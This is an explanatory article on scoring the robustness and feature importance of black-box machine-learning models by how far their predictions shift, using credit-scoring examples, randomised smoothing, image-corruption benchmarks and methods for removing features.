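# Measuring the robustness and explainability of black-box models by how far their predictions shift

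## What is being compared, and why?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a question, into a prediction. Testers can query a black-box model for predictions but cannot look inside it. They can still learn something about the model by changing the input and recording how far the prediction moves. Testers use this prediction shift to calculate two kinds of score. A robustness score summarises how little the predictions move under changes that should not matter. An importance score summarises how much the predictions, or their errors, change when testers withhold part of the input, and is used to explain what the model relies on.

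### One model, three queries

Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. The model uses two features, monthly income and utilisation (the share of available credit that the applicant has drawn). The lender declines anyone whose estimate is above 0.25. An applicant earns 4,000 a month and has a utilisation of 0.5. The tester sends the model three queries.

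| Query | Income | Utilisation | Estimate | Shift | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data as submitted | 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.300 | | decline |
| Income slightly altered | 4,040 | 0.5 | 0.298 | −0.002 | decline |
| Income removed | 6,000 (the average) | 0.5 | 0.200 | −0.100 | approve |

The estimates come from a formula that the tester never sees: 0.40, minus 0.05 for every thousand of income, plus 0.20 times utilisation.

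The model cannot run without an income, so in the third query the tester enters the average income among the lender's applicants. Leaving the field blank might still give the model information. For example, the scorecards in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), which use 150,000 credit records, put applicants with no stated income in a separate category. The tester could also use another replacement or retrain the model without income, and these choices can give different answers.

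US lenders do something close to the third query when they reject an applicant because of a credit score. They must give the applicant the principal reasons, or notice of a right to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts two ways of picking those reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, taken either over people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark or over all applicants. For a formula as simple as the one above, the second method is the same calculation as the third query. Income contributes −0.20 for this applicant and −0.30 for the average one, a difference of 0.10.

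An importance score depends on which average a case is compared with, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that average. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and used the same model to compare one declined applicant with two groups of passing applicants. The declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and a utilisation of 53 percent. Against a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency made up the largest part of the shortfall. Against passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, whose utilisation averaged 27 percent, revolving credit (card balances and the like) made up the largest part.

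### The recipe

*Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution* (Lee, Sood and Craven, 2018) presents the general procedure as a short algorithm with four steps. It perturbs a feature across a set of test cases, records the change in the model's output or error, and summarizes the changes in one statistic. The procedure was meant to measure feature importance, but it yields robustness scores just as well if the perturbation is harmless.

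1. Choose the inputs: one applicant, or several thousand.
2. Alter them, either by a harmless change (a rounding error, a typing mistake, a paraphrase) or by removing a feature.
3. Measure the difference between the output on the original and the output on the altered version.
4. Summarise the differences, by their average or by the worst case.

Write $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for an original input, $x_i'$ for its altered version and $d$ for the measure of difference. The average score over $n$ inputs is then

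$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_i')\big),$$

and the worst-case score is the largest of the $n$ differences. These can be far apart. If 999 applicants' estimates move by 0.002 and one applicant's moves by 0.4, the average is 0.0024 and the worst case is 0.4. The average is the natural choice for accidents that strike at random, and the worst case for somebody who is looking for the weak spot.

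Averaging shifts with their signs can also hide a model's sensitivity, because increases and decreases cancel. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), cutting applicants' credit scores by 10% raised the predicted probability of default by about 0.05, and raising the scores by 10% lowered it by about 0.035. The signed average of these shifts is about 0.0075, which makes the model look almost insensitive to credit scores, even though the average size of the shifts is about 0.0425.

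Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that many explanation methods work by removing features and observing how the model's behaviour changes. They sorted 26 published methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which aspect of the model's behaviour it tracks, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Several well-known methods differ in only one of these choices. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggest looking past attribution (scores that credit a prediction to its features) and towards structured "what if" changes to the inputs. The two approaches are closer than they sound, because many attribution methods themselves make what-if changes and then summarise the results in a particular way.

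### Reading the shift

The second and third queries involve the same subtraction, but the tester had a prior expectation about the right answer only for the second. A 1% difference in income is about the size of a rounding error, so a sensible estimate should barely move, and a shift of 0.002 is reassuring. In the third query, a shift of 0.10 means that the model relies on income for this applicant. Whether it should is a question about lending. Most lenders would worry if a model ignored income, but they might also worry if removing the applicant's postcode had the same effect, because the model would then be relying on postcode.

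In *Model-agnostic interpretation by visualization of feature perturbations*, Marcílio-Jr, Eler and Breve (2021) use both readings. They multiply a feature by a weight and check how well the model still performs. If performance holds up, they call the model stable to that feature, and if it falls, they call the feature important. In their illustration, multiplying one feature by 1.3 lowers performance from 0.98 to 0.68. That drop alone doesn't show whether the model is fragile or the feature is important. The model is fragile if errors of 30% are common when people record the feature, but it may be responding correctly if a value 30% higher describes a really different case.

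Some changes should move the output in a known direction. In the credit-score test above, a worse score should raise the predicted risk, and it did. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* treats this as validating both the model's logic and the reliability of its explanations. The first claim is reasonable for the features tested, but the second goes too far, because a response in the right direction is compatible with many wrong explanations.

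### What the tester gets to see

A tester who received only the lender's decisions would have seen decline, decline, approve. On that evidence, the 1% change had no effect and the removal had the largest possible effect. Probabilities measure the effects more finely. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) distinguishes three levels of classifier output: the raw scores computed before conversion to probabilities, the probabilities, and the single winning label. Its "strict black-box" setting uses the probabilities, on the grounds that most commercial services return them.

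Papers differ on what counts as black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count a model's sampling probabilities as grey-box access, meaning a limited view of its inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also lists access to log-probabilities separately from black-box access, which it treats as the minimum an auditor needs. For measuring prediction shifts, it is more convenient to let "black-box" cover whatever a service returns in answer to a query, because the method is the same for every kind of output. Precision does vary with the kind of output, so a score means little unless the reader knows which kind was used.

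A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, according to *LLM-FACETS* (2026). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities, and only for 5 to 20 tokens at each step.

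The values also vary when the input stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. They attribute such fluctuation to other requests the service is processing at the same time and to differences in hardware and software. A careful tester therefore sends the unaltered input several times before altering it, because a shift between two single queries that is no bigger than this fluctuation is not evidence that the alteration had an effect.

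If a service returns only text, the tester can estimate token probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) does this with up to 16 samples per prompt. That can be enough for its purpose, which depends more on the ranking of the probabilities than on their exact values. Measuring prediction shifts requires more precise estimates. If the true probability is 0.30, an estimate from 16 samples has a standard error of about 0.11, which is larger than the effect of removing income in the example. To have a chance of detecting the effect of the 1% change, the tester needs a standard error of 0.001, which requires 210,000 samples.

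### One applicant or many, shifts or errors

A local score describes one prediction, while a global score describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A feature can have a large influence globally even if it has none on a particular prediction. Suppose the lender's formula capped income at 7,000 a month. Small changes in income would not affect the prediction for an applicant who earns 9,000, though income would still affect the predictions for most other applicants.

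*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines the distinction precisely. A feature is globally null if the model's output does not depend on it anywhere, and locally null at a particular input if the output does not depend on it in some neighbourhood of that input. A globally null feature is locally null at every input, but a feature that is locally null at one input need not be globally null. The paper measures global dependence as the largest gap $|f(x) - f(x')|$ between any two inputs that differ only in the feature in question. This is the four-step recipe with every possible input in step one and the worst case in step four. Testers can't query every possible input, so testing can show that a model depends on a feature but can rarely show that it doesn't.

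A tester can measure a prediction shift without knowing the correct answers, because it only compares the model's predictions before and after the change. To measure a loss in accuracy, the tester has to compare both sets of predictions with what actually happened, such as which borrowers defaulted. For a new loan, that may take a year or more to find out.

The two measures can disagree. For example, four applicants might all have a utilisation of 0.5, with two earning 4,000 and two earning 8,000. One person in each pair later defaults. The model estimates 0.30 for the first pair and 0.10 for the second. If the average income of 6,000 replaces the income in every application, all four estimates become 0.20.

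| | No outcomes needed | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant (earns 4,000, defaults) | estimate moves from 0.30 to 0.20 | squared error rises from 0.49 to 0.64 |
| All four applicants | average size of shift: 0.10 | average squared error falls from 0.35 to 0.34 |

Every prediction moved by 0.10, and the model became slightly more accurate overall. The lender's decisions are right for two of the four applicants both before and after. Income is therefore important when measured by prediction shift, even though the model is no less accurate without it. Both results are correct because the model relies on income, which carries no information about default in this small group.

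Something similar happens with real data. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) ranks features with SHAP, a method that scores each feature by its average contribution to a prediction across all subsets of the other features. GenHlth ranked first, but removing it changed the model's accuracy of 0.7318 by only 0.0097, probably because other features carry much of the same information. Much later in the same exercise, accuracy rose after the removal of Stroke, another top-ranked feature.

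Sudjianto and Burakov separate the two questions by using a different measure for the second, which is how much a feature adds about default once the rest of the record is known. Suppose applicants with the same remaining record default 10 percent of the time, and the applicant's card data raise that figure to 20 percent. The odds of default go from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, and the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81, is the evidence in the card data. A feature can score near zero on this measure and still account for a large part of the model's output. Raskutti and colleagues make a similar distinction with risk-based nullity, which holds when the best model that uses the feature has no lower error than the best model without it. This depends on the data and the family of models, and doesn't determine how any one trained model uses the feature.

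### Where the idea came from

These questions came up early with simulation models, because a large simulation can be as opaque as a neural network and each run may take a lot of computing time. In 1991 Max Morris proposed changing one input at a time, from several different starting points, and reporting the mean and standard deviation of each input's effects. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean, so later analysts have tended to use the mean of their absolute sizes. Ilya Sobol's method instead divides the variance of the output among the inputs and their interactions. For example, it might assign 60% to one input, 30% to another, and 10% to the two acting together.

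The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. According to *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019), Breiman shuffled one feature's values among the cases that a tree had not trained on, measured how much the tree's error rose, and averaged the increase over the trees. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes the result as a drop in predictive accuracy, so it is a loss measure and requires correct answers. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) prefers the term "model reliance" to "importance", which is probably the better name for how much a model depends on a feature for its accuracy.

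The term "prediction shift" has a separate use in research on recommender systems, where an attacker creates fake user profiles to raise a product's predicted rating. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) takes its formula from work by Mobasher and colleagues in 2007. The formula is the predicted rating after the attack minus the predicted rating before it, averaged over the users who have not rated the product. The result keeps its sign because the attacker cares whether the rating goes up or down. Unlike the credit tester, who changes only the inputs to a finished model, the attacker changes the data from which the system learns.

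Researchers in that field soon found that the shift alone was not enough. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) notes that many studies prefer the hit rate, the fraction of users whose list of top recommendations includes the product, because a higher rating alone does not show how powerful the attack was. The paper's own measure divides the shift by the largest increase the rating scale allows. On a five-point scale, a rise from 4.0 to 4.5 is half the possible increase, while a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 is a sixth.

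Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to mislead a model, focuses on the worst case. Most of it concerns images and text. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) apply it to lending, which the EU's AI Act classes as a high-risk use. They define robustness as the stability of predictions under unexpected, noisy or adversarial inputs, and they attack only features that an applicant can alter. Some of their attacks need more than black-box access because they use the model's gradients, which show how the prediction responds to small changes in each input. A tester without gradients has to search by trial and error. In the lender's simple model the search would be short, because an applicant with an estimate of 0.251 gets under the cut-off by overstating monthly income by 20.

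## How do prediction shifts become a robustness score?

Testers usually turn prediction shifts into a robustness score by averaging the shifts, counting how often the decision changes, or searching for the largest shift that a limited change to the input can cause. The same model can do well on one of these scores and badly on another.

### Three summaries

Write $f(x)$ for the model's numerical output, $c(x)$ for the decision or class that follows from it, and $\delta$ for a change to the input. For a single input $x$,

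$$\text{average shift} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\big|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big|$$

$$\text{flip probability} = \Pr\nolimits_{\delta}\big(c(x+\delta)\neq c(x)\big)$$

$$\text{worst shift} = \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\big|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big|$$

The average shift and the flip probability treat $\delta$ as random, so the tester has to specify its distribution. For the worst shift, the tester only has to choose a distance $r$ and a way of measuring it. Averaging any of these over many inputs gives a score for the whole model.

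For a lender, the average shift is how far estimates typically move when the data contain errors. The flip probability is how often those errors would change a decision, and the flip rate in a test estimates it. The worst shift is the most a dishonest applicant could gain by misreporting within the limit $r$.

Suppose the lender's recorded monthly incomes contain normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 500. An error of 500 moves the estimate by 0.025. Two applicants each have a utilisation of 0.5, and both are declined because their estimates are above 0.25.

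| | Earns 4,000 | Earns 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| Average shift | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Flip probability | 2.3% | 34% |
| Worst shift if income is wrong by up to 1,500 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The average and worst shifts are the same for both applicants because the formula is linear. The flip probability differs because the second applicant is much closer to the cut-off.

Banks use scores of this kind. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes one from the model-risk group at Wells Fargo. The group alters each record many times, takes the root mean square of the prediction shifts, and averages the result over all records. For the two applicants above, this would give 0.025, slightly more than the average shift, because squaring gives large shifts more weight. The group scales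 the noise to each feature's standard deviation and can make related features move together, so that the altered records still look like real ones. It also suggests the largest sampled shift as a worst-case measure, but this is only a lower bound on the worst shift and can be far below it for a model with many inputs.

### Why a model can pass a noise test and fail an attack

Take a linear model with $d$ equally weighted inputs, $f(x) = w(x_1 + \dots + x_d)$, and allow each input to change by $e$. In the worst case all the inputs move in the same direction and the output moves by $wde$. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, most of the changes cancel. The variances add up to $d w^2 e^2$, so the typical (root-mean-square) shift is $we\sqrt{d}$. The ratio is

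$$\frac{wde}{we\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}.$$

An image of 100 by 100 grey pixels has 10,000 inputs, so the worst change moves the output 100 times as far as a typical random change. With $w = 0.001$ and $e = 0.01$, those shifts are 0.1 and 0.001. If the output is 0.05 from the cut-off, a random change would have to be 50 standard deviations out to flip the decision, so no tester will see that happen, but an attacker can flip it by changing each pixel by half the permitted amount.

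*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that adversarial examples don't require a strange or highly non-linear model, because many tiny changes to the input can add up to one large change in the output if they all push it in the same direction.

Real classifiers are not linear, but the result still holds if the boundary between classes does not bend too sharply. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that, under this condition, an input has to move about $\sqrt{d}$ times as far in a random direction as in the worst direction before its class changes. The paper also shows that an attacker who can search only a randomly chosen subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change about 10 times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. That change may still be too small to notice in a photograph.

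A black-box tester cannot easily find the worst direction. For a linear model no search is needed, because the worst shift is $e$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Vora and Samala (2022), in *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness*, apply the same idea to image classifiers. They query the model at points around an input, fit a linear model to the answers with LIME (a widely used explanation method), and average the absolute weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this "brittle-score" ranked six models correctly apart from one tie. But it fell only from 0.6028 to 0.5956 while accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 67%. On the larger ImageNet collection, scores computed from 100 images ranged only from 0.74309 to 0.74341. The paper gives no margins of error, so it would be rash to choose between two models on differences that small.

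### What 3,000 draws without a flip can show

Estimating a flip probability is easier. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% for $n = 3{,}000$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

A tester who sees no flips in 3,000 draws can say with 95% confidence that the flip probability is at most about 0.1%. The bound after $n$ draws with no flips is about $3/n$, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million draws.

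The bound's scope depends on what the 3,000 draws are. If they are all alterations of one application, the bound applies to that application. If the tester picks 3,000 applications at random and alters each once, the bound applies to the average over all applications, and the predictions for a few of them could still flip nearly every time.

The bound also holds only for the noise distribution the tester used. In the 10,000-pixel example, 3,000 random draws would produce no flips, and the tester would correctly conclude that random flips are rare, even though the attack would still work.

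Some researchers think the probability is the better target. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents robustness to most perturbations, rather than all, as a middle way between average-case and worst-case approaches. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PRBench*, a benchmark for this kind of robustness, that many applications only need to keep the risk below an acceptable level. This standard is sensible for sensor noise and typing errors, but not for attacks.

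### Turning noisy votes into a guarantee

Random draws can nevertheless produce a guarantee against attackers, if the tester is willing to change the classifier. The method is called randomised smoothing, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible version of the guarantee for Gaussian noise. It works like this:

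1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every number in each copy.
2. Have the original model classify each copy.
3. Return the class that gets the most votes.

These steps define a new classifier, the smoothed classifier. When an attacker moves the input a short distance, the cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much, regardless of the original model.

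Cohen and colleagues worked out how much it can change. Suppose the winning class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes, where $p_A$ is more than half. If the attacker moves the input a distance $s$, the winner's share is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{s}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case is an original model with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. The share stays above one half, and the class therefore stays the same, as long as $s$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

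Because none of the 3,000 draws flipped the prediction, we can be 95% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.999, which gives a radius of $3.09\sigma$. With 10,000 inputs, the noise has a length of about $100\sigma$. The guarantee therefore covers deliberate changes only about one thirtieth as long as the random noise that the model tolerated.

In their ImageNet experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick a class and 100,000 more to estimate its share, at 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per image. The best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct with a guarantee on 49% of the images and had an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. An attacker with a radius of 1 could change one pixel across its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

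The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that runs the original model once per input does not get it. It covers changes within a certain straight-line (Euclidean) distance of the input, and a small rotation of an image may fall well outside that distance because it changes so many pixels. There is also a small chance that the sample of votes was misleading. Finally, the guarantee is only that the answer stays the same within that distance, not that the answer is correct.

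### Fog, blur and snow

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two tests built around ordinary image problems, which account for more of the damage to real photographs than Gaussian noise and attacks do. The tests became a common reference point for image models.

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The measure is the error rate, so it requires correct labels. Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For corruption type $c$ and severity $s$,

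$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

ResNet-50, a later network, averaged 76.7% over the 15 types, but nearly all of its apparent gain in robustness over AlexNet was a gain in ordinary accuracy. It made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%). Measured by how much the errors *increased* under corruption, it scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%.

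ImageNet-P measures flips and needs no labels. It consists of short sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image gradually tilts, brightens, slides or changes size. The score is the share of steps at which the predicted class differs from the one for the previous frame or, in noise sequences, the one for the clean image. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this share the "flip probability" and its ratio to AlexNet's figure the "flip rate", so it matters which of the two a paper reports. In sequences where the image changed size, the predicted class from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed at 15.6% of the steps, or between four and five times over 30 steps, although the object in the picture stayed the same.

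### Does robustness carry over?

Tests in 2019 already showed that robustness to corruptions and robustness to gradual changes only sometimes improve together. Batch normalisation, a standard training technique, made one network more robust to corruptions but less robust to gradual changes. Larger networks improved on both. Surprisingly, an adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed cut prediction flips under gradual changes by 41% on a small version of the test.

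If no change within a distance $r$ can move the output by more than a small amount, then random changes within $r$ can't either, so robustness to worst-case changes implies some robustness to random ones. The reverse does not follow, as the 10,000-pixel example shows. A comparison of 229 models on seven image datasets by Zhang and colleagues fits this pattern. Adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case alterations of its examples, usually improved robustness to random changes too, in most cases more than methods designed for that purpose did. The gains from those methods came at the expense of robustness to attacks, but the models kept higher accuracy on clean images and a smaller gap between training and test performance.

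The logic does not extend to changes outside the distance $r$, such as fog, or to a new population of inputs. Researchers have often described a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to shifts in the data, but *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that it is not universal. The paper studies training data with a misleading correlation, such as one that holds in 95% of training cases but not in the test data. Adversarial perturbations can help in this setting, depending on how strong the correlation is and how easily the features separate the classes. A tester who cares about both kinds of robustness therefore needs to measure both.

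Benchmarks also become outdated. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that images from the web already include plenty of blur and JPEG compression. Models trained on them may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because its distortions are familiar, and could still fail on new ones. Their replacement benchmark uses six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to these models. 2025 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, had considerable trouble with them, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich had called the classifiers of 2019 "decidedly subhuman".

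### Modelling the errors that really occur

If robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence about robustness to another, it makes sense to test the changes that will occur in use. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) does this for one prediction at a time. For example, an insurer whose rejected customer challenges the decision would want to show that slightly different data would have led to the same result.

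A model's robustness score can be defined as one minus the probability that an error in the input flips its prediction. Each input has its own distribution of errors, which someone who knows the application has to supply. For instance, a thermometer may be less accurate at high temperatures, and a percentage cannot go above 100. The tester then draws samples from the distribution, queries the model, and counts how often the prediction flips.

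They argue that the distance to the nearest flip, which others had proposed as a general robustness score, is not a good substitute. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if their income and time in the job both exceed fixed limits. One approved applicant is above the income limit by one standard deviation of the recording error, and far above the job limit. Another is above both limits by one standard deviation. They are equally close to a rejection, but if the errors are independent and normal, the flip probability is 16% for the first applicant and 29% for the second, because an error in either measurement could cause the second applicant to be rejected.

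Scher and Trügler also tested a realistic case, a neural network that predicts from 10 weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport will be below 10 kilometres. The weather data include 10 alternative versions for each hour, which give a direct estimate of how uncertain the inputs are. Most predictions hardly ever flipped, and none had a flip probability above 50%. The 50% result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because if the errors are symmetrical and the boundary is roughly straight, the flip probability cannot exceed 50%, however poor the model is. A more useful finding is that ranking the predictions by distance gave a different order from ranking them by flip probability, so an insurer or an airport that used distance to decide which cases to double-check would pick some of the wrong ones.

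The bound from 3,000 draws is the same for 10 inputs as for 10,000, so the paper's claim that this sampling method must fail with many inputs seems too pessimistic. It is harder to describe how the errors vary together when there are 10,000 inputs. Random draws will also miss rare flips.

If nobody knows how large the input errors will be, the tester can try a range of sizes. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, repeatedly add Gaussian noise to the numerical inputs and find the 95th percentile of the model's mean squared error across the repetitions. They divide this by the error on clean inputs and plot the ratio against the size of the noise, calling the result a robustness curve. They also define a measure of prediction shift alone, the average of $(f(x)-f(x+\delta))^2$, but the curves use the model's error and so require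 correct answers.

Curves from different datasets can be compared by fitting an S-shaped function to each and calculating an index from 0 to 1, where higher means more robust. The index and the raw curves lead to quite different conclusions. The noise below is measured in standard deviations of each input.

| Dataset | Noise at which the error bound is twice the clean error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
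| US cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | more than 1 | 0.28 |

The model with the highest index also has the error that doubles soonest. Its only input is the calendar year, and an error of about half a year in that input is enough to double the model's error. The two measures disagree because the index first rescales every curve to the same height, which removes the information about how much the error grows. On the fitted curve for cancer deaths, the bound reaches more than 90 times the clean error when the noise is one standard deviation, but the curve is still climbing at that point, so after rescaling it appears to rise late. The doubling point is easier to interpret, but Levene and Harris tested the cancer and flu models on the same 31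 data points they had trained them on, which makes the clean error small and the ratio large.

### The model that never changes its answer

Levene and Harris remark that measuring robustness makes no sense for a model that fits its data badly. The extreme case is a constant model, which gives the same output for every input and so gets the best possible robustness score despite being useless. Its average shift, flip probability and worst shift are all zero, and randomised smoothing with unlimited votes would give it an infinite radius.

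Scores that count correct answers are harder to game by always giving the same prediction. A model that labels every image "toucan" gets a perfect score on ImageNet-P because its predictions never change, but it is wrong about 999 times in 1,000 on ImageNet-C. Zhang and colleagues define robustness as the probability that the altered input gets the *correct* label, so a constant model also does badly on their benchmark.

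A robustness score and an accuracy score aren't always enough. If 10% of a lender's applicants default, a model that approves everyone is right 90% of the time and never changes its prediction. The tester also needs some changes that *should* alter the answer, such as replacing a low income with a high one for an applicant whom the lender ought to approve at the higher income. The invented figures below show why all three measurements are necessary.

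| Model | Correct decisions | Flips after harmless changes | Flips after changes that should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful model | 94% | 2% | 90% |
| Same model with every decision reversed | 6% | 2% | 90% |
| Approves everyone | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Reversing every decision leaves both flip rates unchanged, so only accuracy distinguishes the reversed model from the original. The model that approves everyone has respectable accuracy and the best result on harmless changes, and fails only in the last column. Prakash R and colleagues similarly want predictions to be stable under small changes, but if large changes to important variables have little effect, they suspect that the model is too flat and has not learned enough from the data.

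Milder versions of this problem occur in well-regarded models. In 2019 Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues described image classifiers as excessively invariant, because an image's content could change while the model's output stayed the same. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues took models with strong or even proven robustness and made small changes to images, within the distance that the robustness covered, that altered the right answer according to human labellers. The models kept their old answers, as their training or guarantees required, and those answers were now wrong. Any score for the worst shift within a distance $r$ assumes that no change within that distance should alter the answer. If $r$ is too large for that to be true, a model can get a better score by ignoring changes that should alter its answer.

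## How can a feature be removed from a finished model?

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so testers have to simulate removing a feature. They can replace it with a fixed baseline value, a value drawn from the whole dataset (marginal replacement), or a value that is plausible given the other features (conditional replacement). They can also retrain the model without the feature (refitting). When features are correlated, the choice of method alone can change an importance score by a factor of ten.

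### What goes in the gap

| | Income in a loan application | A patch of a photograph | "not" in "the food was not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline value | the average income | a grey square | a blank marker |
| Marginal replacement | the income of a randomly chosen applicant | the same patch of a randomly chosen photograph | a random word from other reviews |
| Conditional replacement | the income of an applicant with a similar record | a patch that an image generator paints to match the surroundings | a word that a language model predicts for the gap, such as "very" |
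| Refitting | train without the income column | train with that patch blanked out of every photograph | train on reviews with "not" deleted |

Most of the image methods in the survey by Covert and colleagues replace the removed features with zeros, a blur or some other default. Most of the methods for tabular data sample replacement values or train separate models.

Using a baseline value needs the least computation, at one extra query per case, but no value is neutral for every case. If the baseline is the average income, an applicant who earns exactly the average gets an income score of zero, even though the model relies on income. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend this kind of result in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, arguing that an average value doesn't help explain why a prediction differs from the average. Their defence is weaker when the relationship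 between the feature and the prediction is curved. If both cold and heat raise hospital admissions, a model given the average temperature will predict unusually few admissions.

Marginal replacement uses the feature's whole range of values. A single random draw is noisy, so the tester has to repeat it. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) notes that two common software packages shuffle each feature 5 times by default, although experts recommend at least 30.

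Conditional replacement requires a second model, one of the features themselves, to estimate which incomes are plausible for somebody with a given utilisation, job and postcode. A simple way is to sort the cases into bins by the related features and shuffle incomes only within each bin. This works for one or two related features, but with many, the bins have to be wide to contain enough cases, and the replacements become unrealistic again.

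A good conditional replacement may also restore the information the tester meant to remove. For example, a language model that fills the gap in "Paris is the capital of ___" will write "France". The replacement is working as intended, because the rest of the sentence contains that information.

Refitting takes one training run per feature, or 1,024 runs to cover every combination of 10 features. It also requires the training data and procedure, which a black-box tester rarely has. Because refitting produces a different model, the score describes how predictions would change if the developers had trained without the feature, not how the finished model uses it. That comparison makes sense for a table column but usually not for an image patch, because the top left corner, for example, shows something different in every photograph.

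Some developers avoid the problem by hiding random features during training, so that the finished model can handle missing features. They have to do this before the tester receives the model.

### One model, four scores

For example, a model might compute $f = x_1 + x_2$ from two normally distributed features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whose correlation is 0.9. The outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus unpredictable noise, so no model can predict it better. For a case with $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, the model outputs 2.5.

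| Removal of $x_1$ | In this case | New output | Mean squared shift over all cases | For any correlation $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean as baseline | $x_1$ becomes 0 | 1.0 | 1 | $1$ |
| Permutation | $x_1$ becomes another case's value, say −1.2 | −0.2 | 2 | $2$ |
| Conditional draw | $x_1$ becomes a value that is plausible for $x_2 = 1$, say 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.38 | $2(1-\rho^2)$ |
| Refitting | the new model is $1.9x_2$ | 1.9 | 0.19 | $1-\rho^2$ |

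With the mean as the baseline, the shift is $x_1$ itself, which has a variance of 1. Permutation makes the shift the difference between two unrelated values of $x_1$, and their variances add up to 2. The other two scores depend on how much $x_2$ reveals about $x_1$. Once $x_2$ is known,

$$x_1 \sim N(0.9x_2,\; 1-0.9^2) = N(0.9x_2,\; 0.19).$$

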